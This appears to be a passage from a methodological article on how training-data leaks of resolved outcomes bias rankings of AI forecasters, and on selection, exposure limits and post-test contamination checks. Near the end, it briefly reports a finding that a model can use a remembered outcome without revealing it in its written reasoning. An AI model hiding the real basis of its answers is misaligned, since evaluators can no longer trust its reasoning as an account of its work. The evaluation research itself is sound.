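Leaks to a weaker system have the opposite effect. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* compares GPT-5.1 with DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek's.

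| Model | Brier score, late 2024 questions | Brier score, questions after both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.204 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.136 | 0.23 |

GPT-5.1 is slightly better than DeepSeek on the clean questions but far worse on the ones DeepSeek may have seen. Those questions would show negative discrimination between the two, and an audit like Land and Bikel's might flag them. The same audit would pass a question that had leaked only to the stronger system, because the leak would make the question appear to discriminate well.

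An item response model can make the distortion worse. Leaked questions raise the estimated skill of systems with late training cutoffs, and the model then gives more weight to the questions on which those systems do well. If enough questions leak, estimated skill partly measures the training cutoff, and clean questions look less discriminating because performance on them doesn't track the cutoff.

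### How selection can reverse a ranking

Suppose system A has an average Brier score of 0.13 and its training data contains none of the outcomes. System B has a later training cutoff. It scores 0.16 on clean questions and 0.02 on questions whose outcomes are in its training data. If 10% of the questions have leaked to B in this way, its average is 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.146, so A still correctly ranks ahead of B.

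Now an organiser selects questions by their discrimination, estimated from the results of a larger group of systems. The systems in that group with later cutoffs are mostly better forecasters too, so the leaked questions look highly discriminating. If the organiser picks leaked questions at three times the rate of clean ones, their share rises to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 25%.

| Share of leaked questions | A's average | B's average | Leader |
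|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.130 | 0.160 | A |
| 10% | 0.130 | 0.146 | A |
| 21.4% | 0.130 | 0.130 | tie |
| 25% | 0.130 | 0.125 | B |

B now leads, although neither system has changed. The two systems tie when the leaked share of questions equals A's lead on clean questions divided by B's gain from knowing an outcome, or 0.03/0.14 = 21.4%. If leaked questions make up 10% of the pool before selection, B overtakes A once the organiser picks leaked questions about 2.5 times as often as clean ones.

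Adding more questions with the same mix only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong difference, so B's lead would eventually become statistically significant. An adaptive test that stops when its margin of error is small enough would stop with the wrong system ahead.

The closer two systems score on clean questions, the smaller the share of leaked questions needed to reverse their order. If B scored 0.14 on clean questions instead of 0.16, the break-even share would be 8%, so B would lead with the original 10%. If B scored 0.134, the gap between A and B would be about the same as the gaps between several of the leading agents in FutureSearch's tests, and the break-even share would be 3.5%. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the break-even share is about 23%, counting all the late 2024 questions as leaked.

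### Live questions and hidden forecasts

Only live questions fully protect against leaked outcomes. Metaculus, ForecastBench and Prophet Arena have all used them to test AI forecasters, but evaluators must wait for the questions to resolve.

An organiser can save some time by choosing question types on resolved questions and ranking the systems on live ones. This keeps leaked outcomes out of the final ranking, but they may still affect the choice of types. Models seem to have memorised geopolitical outcomes much better than business ones, so geopolitical questions could appear to separate systems better than they do. The organiser would then fill the live round with questions that separate systems less well than expected.

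Hiding human forecasts stops systems from copying a price but doesn't hide the outcome. Even if an organiser blocks known prediction-market sites, as Wang and colleagues do, training data can contain old forecasts. Paleka and colleagues mention a Manifold question about AI at the International Math Olympiad on which people had been betting and explaining their reasoning since May 2023. Hiding prices also makes the test less realistic for users who can look them up.

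### Retiring questions and limiting their use

A set of resolved questions can't be used to test new models once their training data includes the outcomes. Wang and colleagues' software can generate a new set for any past date that their news archive covers, though building the first set of 287 questions took some manual work. Paleka and colleagues show that the time available for using each set is shrinking because developers now release models sooner after their training data ends.

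Retiring questions is a particular problem for adaptive selection, because the organiser also loses the estimates of their difficulty and discrimination. Older models can link the old and new sets because they can answer the new questions without contamination, but their outdated knowledge would make those questions look harder than they are.

Chi and colleagues retire fewer questions by dropping a question only for the models whose cutoff falls after it opened. This removed 195 of 720 combinations of model and question. GPT-5.4's accuracy without search fell from 69.2% on all 120 questions to 52.7% on the 55 that remained, which implies about 83% on the dropped ones. But each model gets a different set of questions, so the organiser has to adjust for difficulty and loses some of the precision of a paired test.

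Exposure limits, which cap how often an adaptive test uses each question, come from educational testing and seem not to have been tested on forecasting questions in published work. They could still reduce the damage from selection. Suppose a bank has 1,000 questions, 100 of which have leaked, and each system answers 200. If the organiser picks leaked questions three times as often as clean ones, each leaked question goes to half of the systems. If each question can go to at most 30% of the systems, leaked questions make up at most 15% of a system's test on average. B then averages 0.139 and A keeps its lead. But the limit applies to good questions too, so the test becomes less efficient.

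The exposure limit has to apply to each question rather than to the average. Li, Tang and colleagues report average exposure below 12% in their adaptive tests of language models on ordinary benchmarks. In the example above, average exposure is 20%, but each leaked question goes to half of the systems. Exposure limits also can't keep an outcome out of training data, because models learn it from the news rather than from other candidates.

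### Checking for leaks after the test

Comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff is the best-tested check. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* shows how to do it well by comparing models with different cutoffs on the same questions and using human forecasts to verify that the older questions weren't easier. The check needs many questions on each side of the cutoff, and it can't identify which questions leaked because it only gives an average for the whole set.

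A low score without search is weaker evidence against contamination. Wang and colleagues conclude that none of their models appears to know the outcomes, because the best scored only 55 on the Brier Index without tools, which is a Brier score of about 0.20. A model that knew 19% of the outcomes and answered 50% on everything else would get the same score. The result therefore rules out widespread contamination, but not a leak large enough to change the ranking of similar systems.

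FutureSearch combined several checks on Claude Opus 5. The model's training data runs to May 2026, and the BTF-3 questions date from late April and May.

- Asked about five prominent events from May, such as the Eurovision winner, Opus 5 got none right. It also missed the winner of golf's Masters in April.
- Its lead over the other models was not larger on questions that resolved close to its cutoff, as it would be if it remembered outcomes.
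- It made fewer forecasts of at least 98% certainty than most of the others, and on no question was it alone in being nearly certain and right.
- In its largest wins, all the important sources it cited dated from before the forecast and were available to every model.

Each check can miss remembered outcomes. A model that remembered 30% of such events would still miss all six about 12% of the time. The confidence check may also miss a lot. In Douven's data, all 11 models with questions from before their cutoff were more accurate on those questions, but only two were significantly more confident. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that a model can use a remembered outcome without showing it in its written reasoning.

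Together, the checks make it unlikely that leaks explain Opus 5's lead. It was ahead of the next single model by 0.011, and to gain that much from memorized outcomes, it would have to have memorized roughly 10% of them. FutureSearch can't rule out a subtler advantage, because later training data includes more of the spring's news, which may help a model search better.

Exam boards also look for answer patterns that are implausible for a candidate's skill, such as getting the hardest questions right and easier ones wrong. The equivalent in forecasting is a system that is nearly certain and right where equally good systems are unsure. One such forecast proves little. But if the other systems put the actual outcome at 60% on each of ten independent questions, and one system gave it at least 98% every time, that system would be right on all ten by luck only 0.6% of the time. An organiser who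 chooses the suspicious questions after seeing the outcomes will find such patterns too easily, so the rule for choosing them has to be fixed in advance. FutureSearch's confidence check is a simple version of this, but the statistical models that exam boards use appear to be untested on forecasters.
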